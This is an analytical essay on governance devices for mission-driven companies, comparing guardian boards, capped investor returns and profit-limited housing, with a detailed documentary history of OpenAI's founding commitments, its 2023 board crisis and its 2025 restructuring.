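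Fried and Reiter accept that such an arrangement could work indefinitely. But a company can't know who its guardians will be in 20 years. Nobody at Unilever in 2000 would have expected the successors of the quiet directors it inherited to fight over the West Bank. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will deliberately install guardians whom investors can't remove. In a shorter summary, they add that any company that does want guardians will probably copy Anthropic, whose stockholders can dismiss its guardians by a supermajority.

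They also warn regulators that if only one or two AI companies have guardians, competitors will take up whatever profitable projects the guardians reject, so the public may gain little.

### How well does the evidence support them?

It is uncertain how much the announcement on Israel harmed Unilever financially, because Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. A Business Insider report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes a 6% drop to rising commodity prices. Unilever was then worth about $150 billion, so 6% is $9 billion, or nearly the whole loss. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a larger figure, $20 billion to $26 billion, but counts several months of price changes, which leaves more room for other causes. According to the same article, state pension funds sold almost $1 billion of their holdings,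 which is less than 1% of what Unilever was worth.

Comparing Unilever with rivals such as Nestlé, which faced similar commodity prices, would help to isolate the effect of the announcement. Without that comparison, it is safe to say only that the dispute caused Unilever a lot of trouble and cost it an unknown amount of money. It is also unclear whether the dispute contributed to the resignation of Unilever's chief executive. Reuters linked his resignation at the time to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. That investor had also urged him to end the boycott, so the dispute may have played a part.

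Whether the directors defeated their own purpose depends on what they wanted. If they wanted less ice cream sold in the territories, they failed, and they gave up the chance to refuse a renewal later. But Zinger would have kept selling even if they had done nothing, so "the opposite of their mission" overstates the difference they made. If they mainly wanted Ben & Jerry's to stop taking part, they partly succeeded, since the company no longer licenses the business and its English trademarks are no longer used there. They also obtained the promise of money for Palestinian farmers. However, the directors treated the transfer as a defeat and went to court over it, which supports Fried and Reiter's reading.

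A costly decision also isn't necessarily a bad one. If a guardian stopped an AI company from releasing a dangerous model and the share price fell by 10%, investors would have lost money because the guardian had done its job. Fried and Reiter accept this point, which is why their case depends on showing harm to the mission as well. That would be very hard to show at an AI company, because if the guardian blocks a release, nobody finds out what the model would have done.

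Their reading of OpenAI is open to dispute for related reasons. They concede that the directors may have dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to safety, in which case the episode is weaker evidence about guardians who pursue a mission too zealously. They count the later departures of Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati as a loss for safety, but both might have left anyway. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the same events to argue almost the reverse, that employees and suppliers with equity were too powerful for the board to control. The board's decision was reversed within a week, which makes it an odd example of excessive power, although the board did have enough power to cause a crisis.

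Fried and Reiter have found only three companies with both outside investors and guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit. At only two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, were investors unable to dismiss the guardians. Both arrangements broke down in public, but two cases are too few to distinguish a serious risk from a near certainty. If each such arrangement had a 40% chance of breaking down in public, both would do so 16% of the time. The count also leaves out Reuters' trustees, whose mission was arguably less at odds with profit. Including them would add a case in which guardians had a veto and didn't use it.

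Guardians' failures are also easier to notice than their successes. A board that persuades its owner to keep a factory open leaves little public evidence, and outsiders know about Waterbury only because the parties later went to court. Fried may know more than he could publish, because he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. He disclosed this but didn't say which side he appeared for.

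The prediction will probably come true, but that won't show that the theory is right, because companies hardly ever installed guardians of this kind before 2021 either. Founders like control and investors like returns, so both have reasons to avoid even guardians that do exactly what they should. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Murati adopted guardians at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. This fits the prediction, but they might just have wanted to run their own companies. Better evidence would be negotiations in which founders proposed guardians and investors refused, citing Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI.

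### The opposite criticism: guardians yield to money

Several legal scholars, whose work Fried and Reiter summarise, expect guardians to do too little. Roberto Tallarita argued in 2023 that OpenAI needed so much cash that "creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". According to Gad Weiss, venture capitalists can make the next stage of funding depend on the company paying less attention to safety, large technology partners can use their influence in the same way, and a founder the company can't do without may refuse to cooperate. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir conclude that directors appointed to serve the public usually lack shareholders' support or financial leverage, which makes their influence "largely symbolic".

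DeepMind fits this criticism better than Ben & Jerry's does, perhaps because Ben & Jerry's didn't need to raise money. Unilever owned all of it and the brand was selling well, so the directors could start a dispute without putting next year's funding at risk. Guardians at an AI company that raises billions every year have to consider the next funding round each time they say no. If that is the main factor, AI guardians will tend to do too little while their companies are short of cash, and the risk of their doing too much will grow if the companies become able to finance themselves.

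Fried and Reiter expect something similar at OpenAI. They doubt that its current directors will provoke another crisis soon. The directors are new, holding one company back does less good now that rivals have caught up, and engineers could take a cancelled project elsewhere. But they think the risk will rise in the long run.

The two criticisms are compatible. A board can give way on many small commercial questions and then risk everything on a single one, and the Ben & Jerry's record, with its 20 years of private compromise before 2021, could be read that way. Such a board would protect AI safety poorly, because safety probably depends more on the small questions.

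### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk have been calmer

Defenders of mission guardians often point to profitable companies that a trust or foundation controls. The Milton Hershey School Trust has about 80% of the votes at Hershey, the American chocolate company, and appoints all of its directors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors at Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker. The people who run the trust and the foundation don't answer to the companies' outside shareholders.

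But the Hershey trust exists to support a school, and it needs Hershey's profits to do so. According to Fried and Reiter, the trustees would violate their duty if they appointed directors who put other goals ahead of profit. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, so the directors must put stockholders first.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has broader aims. It must give the company a stable basis, and it supports medical research, hospital work on diabetes, and "scientific, humanitarian and social purposes". It achieves the first aim just by keeping control, because nobody can buy the company without the foundation's consent. Its other aims require money, most of which has to come from the company.

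Suppose a product would raise profits by 100 but cause 150 in damage to people who aren't customers. A trust that owns half of the company would have 50 more to spend on its school, and preventing the damage isn't part of its mission, so it has the same reason as any other shareholder to approve the product. A guardian whose mission is to benefit humanity should reject it. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, whom Fried and Reiter cite, distinguish companies that a non-profit owns for income from those it owns to pursue a social goal directly. Hershey and Novo Nordisk belong to the first group and OpenAI to the second.

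Even in the first group, the interests of guardians and investors don't match perfectly. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found that the Hershey trust's control had costs for the company's other investors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation could also decide that its humanitarian purpose calls for cheaper medicines, and it's not clear that anything in its objectives would prevent that. But the calm at these companies mostly shows that guardians and investors get along when both want higher profits. It offers little evidence about whether the guardians would resist a profitable but dangerous decision.

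Founders could borrow the idea by giving a guardian a large financial stake, as OpenAI did with its foundation, which owned 26% of the business after the 2025 restructuring. That should reduce conflict with investors, but the guardian, like a government that owns shares in an AI company, would then have a financial reason to approve a risky release.

### Companies without outside investors

Bosch, the German engineering group, and Patagonia, the American outdoor-clothing company, have removed the conflict differently, by giving one body control and another most or all of the money. At Bosch, a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the shares but has no control, while a separate trust holds 93% of the votes. Patagonia's founding family gave all the voting shares to a purpose trust in 2022 and the remaining shares to a non-profit. Neither company has to satisfy investors who bought shares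 to make money.

These structures may protect a mission very well. If Patagonia's trustees want to spend more on repairing old jackets, no shareholder will sue them or threaten to withhold the next round of funding. But the family could set up this structure because it already owned the whole company and was willing to give it away. It didn't have to persuade outsiders to invest without getting control.

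An AI lab faces that problem almost immediately. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026, and no clothing company has needed close to that much to grow. A lab could in principle take investors' money first and buy them out later, but the buyout becomes more expensive as the lab succeeds. Investors and employees held 74% of OpenAI in late 2025. If they still held that share at its November 2026 valuation, buying them out would cost about $925 billion.

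## Capped returns: limits on profit that bind only after success

A cap on returns fixes in advance how much investors can earn, and any profit beyond that goes to the mission. OpenAI adopted a cap in 2019, when the limit was far above anything its investors had earned, and dropped it in 2025, at about the time it would have begun to cost them money. New York's limited-profit housing and Britain's community interest companies have had profit limits for longer, so they show more clearly what owners and legislators do when a limit starts to bind.

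### OpenAI's cap and its changing terms

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit partnership under its non-profit because it expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced that first-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Employees' returns were also capped, and any excess would go to the non-profit. OpenAI would negotiate a separate cap with each later investor and expected the multiples to fall as it made progress.

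A limit of 100 times is less generous than it looks if the lab will probably fail. An investor who gives the lab a one in 50 chance of success has to earn 50 times her money if it succeeds to break even on average. Still, OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. Directors with a financial stake could not vote on payouts or on other conflicts between investors and the mission. But the company also wrote that it might update the structure "as the world changes", so investors and donors had some warning.

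At first the multiples fell. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round, so the cap of 100 times the investment did not necessarily apply to it. According to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors. Documents from Musk's lawsuit fit that remark. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) put Microsoft's investment at about $13 billion, so the $92 billion target was roughly seven times the investment.

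The same documents confirmed that the cap would weaken over time. From 2025, Microsoft's target would rise by 20% a year, GeekWire reported from the courtroom. Newspapers had mentioned such an increase in 2023, but OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged it when the post on the profit cap appeared. At that rate, $92 billion becomes $191 billion after four increases and about $570 billion after ten. Investors could reasonably expect some increase for waiting, but this one was far more than enough. At a discount rate of 10%, $570 billion in ten years is worth about $220 billion now, more than twice the original $92 billion. A cap that rises by 20% a year limits only investments that grow faster than that, and few large companies sustain such growth for long.

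### What a cap costs investors, and when

Suppose investors put in $1 billion and their returns are capped at 100 times that amount. The table shows their position, in billions of dollars, as the company becomes more valuable.

| Value of their claim without a cap | What they receive under the cap | What the cap costs them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 150 | 100 | 50 |
| 300 | 100 | 200 |

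The last column also shows the most investors would pay to have the cap lifted. At 20, they have no reason to object to it. At 300, they would gain from any deal that removed it for less than $200 billion. Pressure to remove a cap therefore starts when returns exceed it.

Under a fixed cap, investors give up none of their claim in the second row and two-thirds of it in the last. The cap therefore also rules out the proportional growth that would leave a promise as secure as before.

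Investors also look ahead, so the pressure can begin before the company reaches the cap. If their claim is equally likely to end up worth $20 billion or $300 billion, the cap already costs them $100 billion on average.

A cap on returns may improve safety as well as redistribute money. Suppose investors' returns are capped at 100. A cautious release would leave their claim at 100, while a rushed one has an even chance of raising it to 300 or wiping it out. Without the cap, rushing is worth 150 on average, so investors prefer it. With the cap, rushing is worth only 50, so they prefer caution. The cap weakens the profit motive much as non-profit status does, but only near the limit. If the claim were worth 10 and rushing might raise it to 30, the cap would change nothing.

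Whoever owns the excess has the opposite incentive. In the same example, the non-profit would get nothing from the cautious release and 100 on average from the rushed one. OpenAI's non-profit both controlled the company and owned the excess, so it had a financial reason to take the gamble, and only its directors' loyalty to the mission gave it a reason not to.

### Why OpenAI dropped it

Under the terms agreed in 2023, OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion before the remaining profits went to the non-profit, according to testimony by David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, described in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). OpenAI was worth $157 billion in October 2024 and was reportedly raising money at a $340 billion valuation a few months later, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain,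 a group critical of the change. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would replace capped interests with ordinary stock. When the restructuring closed that October, at a valuation of about $500 billion, Microsoft's 27% stake was worth $135 billion, which was well above its original target and still above that target after it was raised once by 20%.

This timing fits the arithmetic, but only loosely. Investors who joined after 2023 also had claims, which would have raised the $275 billion figure. Buyers may also have paid more for the company because they expected the cap to be removed.

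Altman gave a different reason. In a letter that OpenAI (2025) published, he wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not with many strong competitors. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) This is a weak argument for removing the cap, because if competition keeps profits down, investors will never reach the limit and keeping it costs them nothing. It is a better argument against a complex structure. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told reporters ordinary stock would be easier to understand and would help with acquisitions. Those advantages don't depend on how large profits become.

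The more persuasive explanation is competition for capital. In 2019, OpenAI thought that building AGI would take about $10 billion. In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) pointed to the hundreds of billions that large companies were spending and wrote that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

A cap can put off new investors even if it would rarely apply. Suppose two labs each have a one in ten chance of earning enough to return 20 times an investment, and otherwise return nothing. The lab without a cap returns twice the investment on average. If the other lab caps returns at seven times, it returns 0.7 times the investment on average, so its investors expect a loss. Selling shares at a lower price wouldn't help, because the cap is a multiple of what the investor pays. The capped lab has to raise the multiple or find investors who care about the mission. Rivals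 such as Anthropic and xAI had no cap, so investors who wanted a stake in AI could get one elsewhere.

OpenAI had an interest in saying that investors demanded the change, and Fortune (2024) wrote only that some "may have" declined to invest because of the structure and the cap. But the company reportedly accepted contracts that support the claim. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors in two funding rounds could reclaim up to $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not remove its non-profit controls by certain deadlines. These investors were willing to invest under the old structure on the understanding that it would soon end.

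### What the non-profit received for giving up the excess

Before the change, the non-profit had about 2% of the equity and a right to everything above the caps. Afterwards it had 26%, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Taylor (2025) presented this in *Built to benefit everyone* as "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Although he chairs OpenAI's board, his argument is reasonable, because a right to the excess pays nothing until the company has paid everyone else.

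Whether the price was fair depends on how much OpenAI would eventually have paid out, and when. On Schizer's figures, the non-profit would have received about $6 billion of the first $275 billion and everything after that. A 26% share of all payouts gives it more only if they total less than about $363 billion. At $1 trillion, it would get $260 billion instead of $731 billion. But three annual 20% increases in the caps would have raised the break-even point to about $628 billion, and newer investors' claims would have raised it further. OpenAI has not disclosed its 2025 caps, so outsiders can't finish the calculation.

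The warrant brings back the incentive to gamble, since it pays only if the company does extremely well. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant will lead the non-profit to favour speed when the public needs caution.

Under the definitions used for founding commitments, removing the cap was an agreed renegotiation, and it eroded the commitment because nothing now limits what investors can earn. Investors gladly consented. The non-profit's board consented too, though all but one of its members also sit on the for-profit company's board. Only the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, were clearly independent of the company and its investors. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and negotiation, which won concessions on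 safety and the use of charitable assets. The two offices did not insist on keeping the cap.

### New York's limited-profit housing

From 1926, New York State gave developers tax exemptions for up to 50 years if they accepted a 6% limit on profits. The much larger Mitchell-Lama programme, which began in 1955, lent developers up to 95% of a building's cost on easy terms and cut their property taxes in return for limits on profits and rents. The New York City Comptroller (2004) counted more than 149,000 apartments built in the city under the two programmes. Some were rentals and others were co-ops, whose residents own shares in the building and, as CooperatorNews' *Going Private* explains, can resell them only for about what they paid.

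Legislators weakened the limit almost at once. In 1957 they let Mitchell-Lama owners leave the program, on certain conditions, by paying off the mortgage. Owners with loans from before May 1959 had to stay for 35 years, but those with later loans could leave after 20. Scofield, Combs and Barr (2022) explain the shorter period as a way to encourage building. New York had the same problem as OpenAI, since investors could put their money into projects that didn't limit their profit.

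When the 20 years are up, the gain from leaving can be many times the permitted profit. Suppose a landlord invested $500,000 in a building with 400 apartments, and her profit is limited to 6% of that, or $30,000 a year. If leaving lets her raise the average rent by $100 a month, she earns another $480,000 a year, less the tax relief she gives up.

The Comptroller's figures only partly support the expectation that landlords would leave first where rents could rise most. The table shows percentages calculated from those figures.

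| Borough | Rental apartments that had left by 2004 | Remaining rentals whose owners had given notice |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 29% | 29% |
| Bronx | 32% | 0% |
| Queens | 42% | 0% |
| Brooklyn | 11% | 5% |

The pending exits follow property values closely. Nine of the 11 buildings were in Manhattan, and the Comptroller attributed this to the property market. The earlier exits don't follow property values, since Manhattan had lost a smaller share of its rentals than the Bronx or Queens. This comparison is rough, because neither the city nor the state kept a complete list of exits and prices vary widely within a borough. Still, an owner's reasons for leaving in 1980 may have had little to do with a booming market.

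The difference between rentals and co-ops is much clearer. By 2004 about 27% of the rentals had left the Mitchell-Lama program, compared with 4% of the co-op apartments. In 2022 Scofield and colleagues counted fewer than 96,000 Mitchell-Lama apartments, about 70% of them in co-ops. That implies the number of rentals had fallen by roughly half since 2004, while the number of co-op apartments had hardly changed.

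According to CooperatorNews' *The Mitchell-Lama Buyout Process*, a landlord only has to inform the tenants that she is leaving the program, whereas a co-op long needed a two-thirds vote. The voting rule is probably only part of the explanation. A resident who sells her apartment needs another place to live, and those who stay face higher taxes. But co-op residents also had a lot to gain. At Southbridge Towers in Lower Manhattan, which voted to leave, residents had paid about $17,500 on average. City Limits cites a prediction that a one-bedroom apartment there would sell for $550,000 after an exit, of which the seller would keep $325,000.

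In 2021 the state raised the required vote to 80% and imposed a five-year wait after a failed attempt, Morris (2022) reported. It also banned proxy votes in these decisions, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *New York Amends Its Mitchell-Lama Law*. Staying later became more attractive. The Center Square's *Hochul expands tax relief for NYC co-op residents* reported that the 2025 state budget halved a property tax for nearly 100,000 Mitchell-Lama households in the city. Buildings that stay can still run short of money. Cadman Towers, a Brooklyn Heights co-op where one couple had bought in for $6,000, owed $62 million and couldn't borrow for repairs, according to The Real Deal's *Affordable Cadman Towers owes $62M, can’t borrow for repairs* (2024).

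The US government tried something similar in the 1960s, when it backed cheap 40-year mortgages for private landlords who accepted rent limits and annual dividends of at most 6% of their initial investment. Many could leave the program after 20 years by repaying early. As the first of these dates approached, Congress restricted early repayment, in 1987 and again in 1990, and offered owners incentives to stay. Because Congress had waited until leaving was becoming profitable, the restrictions took away an option that owners were counting on. Owners sued, arguing that the government had promised them this right, and Congress restored it in 1996.

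### Community interest companies in Britain

Britain introduced the community interest company in 2005 for businesses that serve a community and may want outside investors. At first, the yearly dividend on each share was limited to the Bank of England's base rate plus five percentage points, applied to the amount originally paid for the share. When the base rate fell to 0.5% in 2009, an investor could receive at most £55 a year on a £1,000 stake, a low return for the risk of investing in a small social business. The government changed the limit to a flat 20% of the amount paid in 2010, then removed the limit per share in 2014 to make the form simpler and more attractive to investors. The remaining rule limits total dividends to 35% of the profits available for distribution.

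Unlike OpenAI's cap, the remaining rule applies from the first pound of profit. Investors give up the same proportion whether the company earns £10,000 or £10 million, and they know that proportion when they invest.

An asset lock protects the rest. A community interest company can't turn itself into an ordinary company and distribute what it has built up. If it closes, its remaining assets go to a charity or another body with a similar lock. There are tens of thousands of these companies, but they have attracted little share capital. Most are limited by guarantee, so they have no shares to sell and rely on grants, contracts and loans. This may be the founders' choice as much as the investors', since a local youth project has little need for shareholders. Nobody has used the form to raise money on a scale close to that of an AI lab.

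### Exit dates, consent and the ownership of the excess

**Exit dates.** New York's experience is evidence against an automatic exit date. Owners leave, and recorded safety violations also rise. Scofield and colleagues found that Mitchell-Lama buildings had on average 3.5 additional "immediately hazardous" violations in the year before their owners could leave, and 6.35 in the year after. They suspect that landlords neglect the buildings to drive out tenants who pay low rents. Tenants who fear for their homes may also report more faults, so neglect might not explain the whole rise. An AI company would be more likely to delay taking profits. If a cap expired in 2035, the company could reinvest its profits until then, and the excess would never appear. A cap that rises by 20% a year has a similar effect without an announced end date.

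**Consent.** A vote protects a cap only if some of the voters would lose by removing it. New York's landlords stood to gain and could decide alone. Co-op residents also stood to gain, so raising the threshold to 80% only means that more of them must agree. The people who lose most are on years-long waiting lists and have no vote. At OpenAI the investors gained, most of the non-profit's directors had duties to both sides, and the attorneys general could speak for the public only because the company had started as a charity. A lab founded as an ordinary company would have to use its charter to give an outside party a right of consent. Even a cap that owners have no legal way to leave needs someone to defend it. The 1926 housing law apparently gave its early developments no such way, yet the state agency let some owners transfer their buildings to new companies that the limits didn't cover.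 Tenants of one such development, Knickerbocker Village, had to go to court to challenge the agency's reading of the law.

A landlord who leaves the Mitchell-Lama program repays her debts and keeps the whole increase in the building's value, so she pays no more to leave when the gain is larger. At OpenAI, profit above the cap belonged to the non-profit, which came away with shares worth $130 billion. Giving that profit an owner did not save the cap, but it made removing the cap expensive. Removal would probably have been more expensive if the non-profit's directors had sat on no other board and the terms had been public, because critics could then have worked out what the non-profit was giving up.

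Founders could also give the mission a fixed proportion of profits from the start, as the British dividend rule in effect does. Investors would then have no threshold to fight over. They would still pay less for their shares, but the lower price can offset the profits they give up, which it cannot do under a cap set as a multiple of their investment.

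## OpenAI from 2015 to 2026: the documentary record

The cap on returns was one of several promises OpenAI made as it grew from a donor-funded lab into a company worth more than $1 trillion, and most of the others weakened too. Musk's lawsuit made many of the founders' private messages public, so we can compare what they promised with what they were thinking. They were already planning a for-profit company in 2017, when OpenAI had no product or shareholders but was short of money.

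| Date | Commitment | OpenAI's finances at the time | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | A non-profit with no shareholders | $1 billion pledged, little spending planned | For-profit subsidiary in 2019 |
| September 2017 | Altman tells Musk he still favours the non-profit structure | Founders expect to need billions of dollars | The same subsidiary, 18 months later |
| April 2018 | Stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI | No investors expecting a return | Absent from the principles of April 2026, when the company was worth $852 billion |
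| March 2019 | A cap on returns | Billions needed for computers and staff | Removed in 2025, at a valuation of about $500 billion |
| July 2023 | A fifth of its computing power for long-term safety | Worth about $29 billion | Safety team disbanded in May 2024, after a share sale at $80 billion or more |

### What the founders told each other

In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI promised to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, an account of the trial exhibits on techyes.pages.dev, describes an early email in which Musk suggested calling the lab "Freemind" because everyone could use its work freely. He also proposed letting employees convert some of their pay into shares of SpaceX or of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran. Those shares could have made employees rich without rewarding them for a rushed release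 at OpenAI. In 2019 the company instead offered employees a stake in its own profits.

The founders soon qualified the promise of openness in private. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to the others that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building powerful AI, and that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results. Musk replied "Yup". This exchange, which OpenAI published in 2024, makes Musk's complaint about secrecy much less convincing. But a month before Sutskever's email, OpenAI had told the public that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and nobody told the public about the narrower reading.

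The donors didn't fully keep their commitment either. Musk had pushed to announce a $1 billion pledge and offered to cover whatever others didn't give. By OpenAI's account, the non-profit received less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from everyone else, together about 14% of the pledge.

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought they would need billions of dollars, mainly for computers. They agreed to create a for-profit company but disagreed about who would run it. Musk wanted most of the equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, and in September he had a public benefit corporation registered for the purpose. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman objected that his plan could leave him with absolute control over AGI. Musk answered that they could leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would give no more money until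 they had firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote back the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

Brockman was less sure. In a diary entry from that November, which became evidence in the lawsuit, he wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to the non-profit, and that if they became a benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie". In another entry he wondered what would get him to $1 billion. OpenAI has accused Musk's lawyers of quoting the diary selectively.

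These messages are awkward for both sides. Musk was willing to have a for-profit company if he controlled it, so he can hardly have considered the non-profit form essential. Brockman seems to have understood that Musk wanted an assurance and to have doubted that they would honour one. Altman's reply doesn't settle the matter, because he could be enthusiastic about the non-profit structure without promising to keep it.

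Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he told the founders that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that they needed billions a year "immediately or forget it". Three months later they set up the capped-profit subsidiary. Altman sent Musk the announcement in advance, and Musk asked him to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the subsidiary.

### The promise to stop competing

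OpenAI made its most demanding commitment in the Charter it published in April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Under the clause, OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival shared its values, how close the rival was to building AGI, and which of them was ahead. It would therefore never have to stop competing as long as it believed it was in the lead. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", which gave its managers a respectable reason to keep competing whatever the clause required.

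OpenAI had almost nothing to lose in 2018 by promising to step aside for a rival. In February 2023, a month after Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still presented that promise as a safeguard against racing, and the cap on returns as a reason not to release "something potentially catastrophically dangerous" for profit. OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, don't mention stepping aside for a rival, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. By then OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, and keeping the promise could have meant writing off most of that.

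OpenAI doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the clause, since the Charter was still on its website in June 2026. But staff and outsiders can no longer tell whether the company considers itself bound by it. If a safety-conscious rival pulled ahead, OpenAI could cite either document.

The removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement has attracted more attention but is weaker evidence. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links it to the move to a for-profit structure. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the statements year by year and finds that the 2024 version had shrunk to one sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The Charter had used nearly the same sentence since 2018, but it also promised "safe and beneficial AGI", and the shortened statement has nothing equivalent.

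### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years.

The wording of the promise allowed very different amounts of computing power. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023. If it gave the team 20 units every year, safety would get a substantial share at first. If it spread the 20 units over the four years, the team would get five a year. If the company's total then grew to 1,000 units, those five would be half of one percent of it. Because OpenAI tied the promise to the computing power it already had, the promised share would shrink as its total grew, even if OpenAI kept its word.

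By most accounts, OpenAI didn't give its Superalignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised. Citing people familiar with the team, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the team never received anything close to this amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

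The pledge had lasted ten months. OpenAI has never published how much computing power the team used, so outsiders can't calculate the shortfall. Still, this is one of the clearer breaches in OpenAI's history, because the promise was recent and public, and the person meant to receive the computing power said he didn't get enough.

### The five days in November 2023

The non-profit's board had controlled the company since 2019. Investors had no seats on it, most directors held no equity, and the operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The board could dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority. Three directors had left earlier in 2023 and nobody had replaced them, which left six, so four votes were enough.

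On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that day. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, learned of the decision just before the public did.

Over the weekend Altman's supporters negotiated for his return. Sutskever later testified that the directors talked to Anthropic about a merger, but no merger followed. This is the closest anyone at OpenAI is known to have come to combining with a safety-conscious rival, as the Charter had envisaged, though the directors may simply have needed a new chief executive.

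By Monday the directors had appointed their second interim chief executive, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had offered Altman and Brockman a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", and wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. A senior Microsoft executive publicly promised to match their pay. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

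Late on Tuesday the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. Of the directors, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman. The employee share sale that the crisis had endangered went ahead early the next year.

On one reading, financial interests prevailed over the mission. The directors had all the legal power they needed, but employees stood to lose the share sale and Microsoft had made it easy for them to leave. Their threat to leave may have been partly a bluff, since Business Insider reported a few weeks later that some employees had felt pressure to sign and had little wish to work at Microsoft. If it was, the directors gave in before finding out how many employees would actually go.

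The alternative reading is that the directors lost the staff's support through their own conduct. They took a drastic step without preparing anyone and then wouldn't explain it, even to the executives whose support they needed. Employees who cared about the mission had no way to judge whether dismissing Altman would serve it. WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority but hadn't given Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

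Toner disputes part of this account. In May 2024 she said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. If Toner is right, WilmerHale separated trust from safety too sharply, because a board that relies mainly on the chief executive for information can't supervise safety if he misleads it.

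The two readings can both be partly true, but they imply different things for anyone designing a mission guardian. If equity decided the outcome, a more competent board would probably have lost too, and founders should worry most about how they pay their staff. If the board's secrecy decided it, a board that had first collected its evidence and talked to senior staff might have won. The speed of events slightly favours the second explanation, because employees turned on the directors within days, before the directors had given them any argument for the mission to weigh against their shares. But nobody knows how the staff would have reacted to a good explanation. The episode is also a poor test of whether the board could have stopped a dangerous release, because the board wasn't trying to stop one.

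### What the states obtained in the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have sued the company and owned no shares in it. OpenAI has rarely withdrawn a change that would have weakened a founding commitment.

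The restructuring that closed on 28 October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received its 26% stake and kept the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them. The conditions that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out when she declined to object are more specific than anything in the Charter:

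- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must disregard the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety and security committee belonging to the Foundation can require the company to reduce risks, and can stop it from releasing a model.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and see its safety information.
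- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about major changes to its governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a parallel agreement, which includes commitments to protect teenagers who use OpenAI's products and to keep the company in California.

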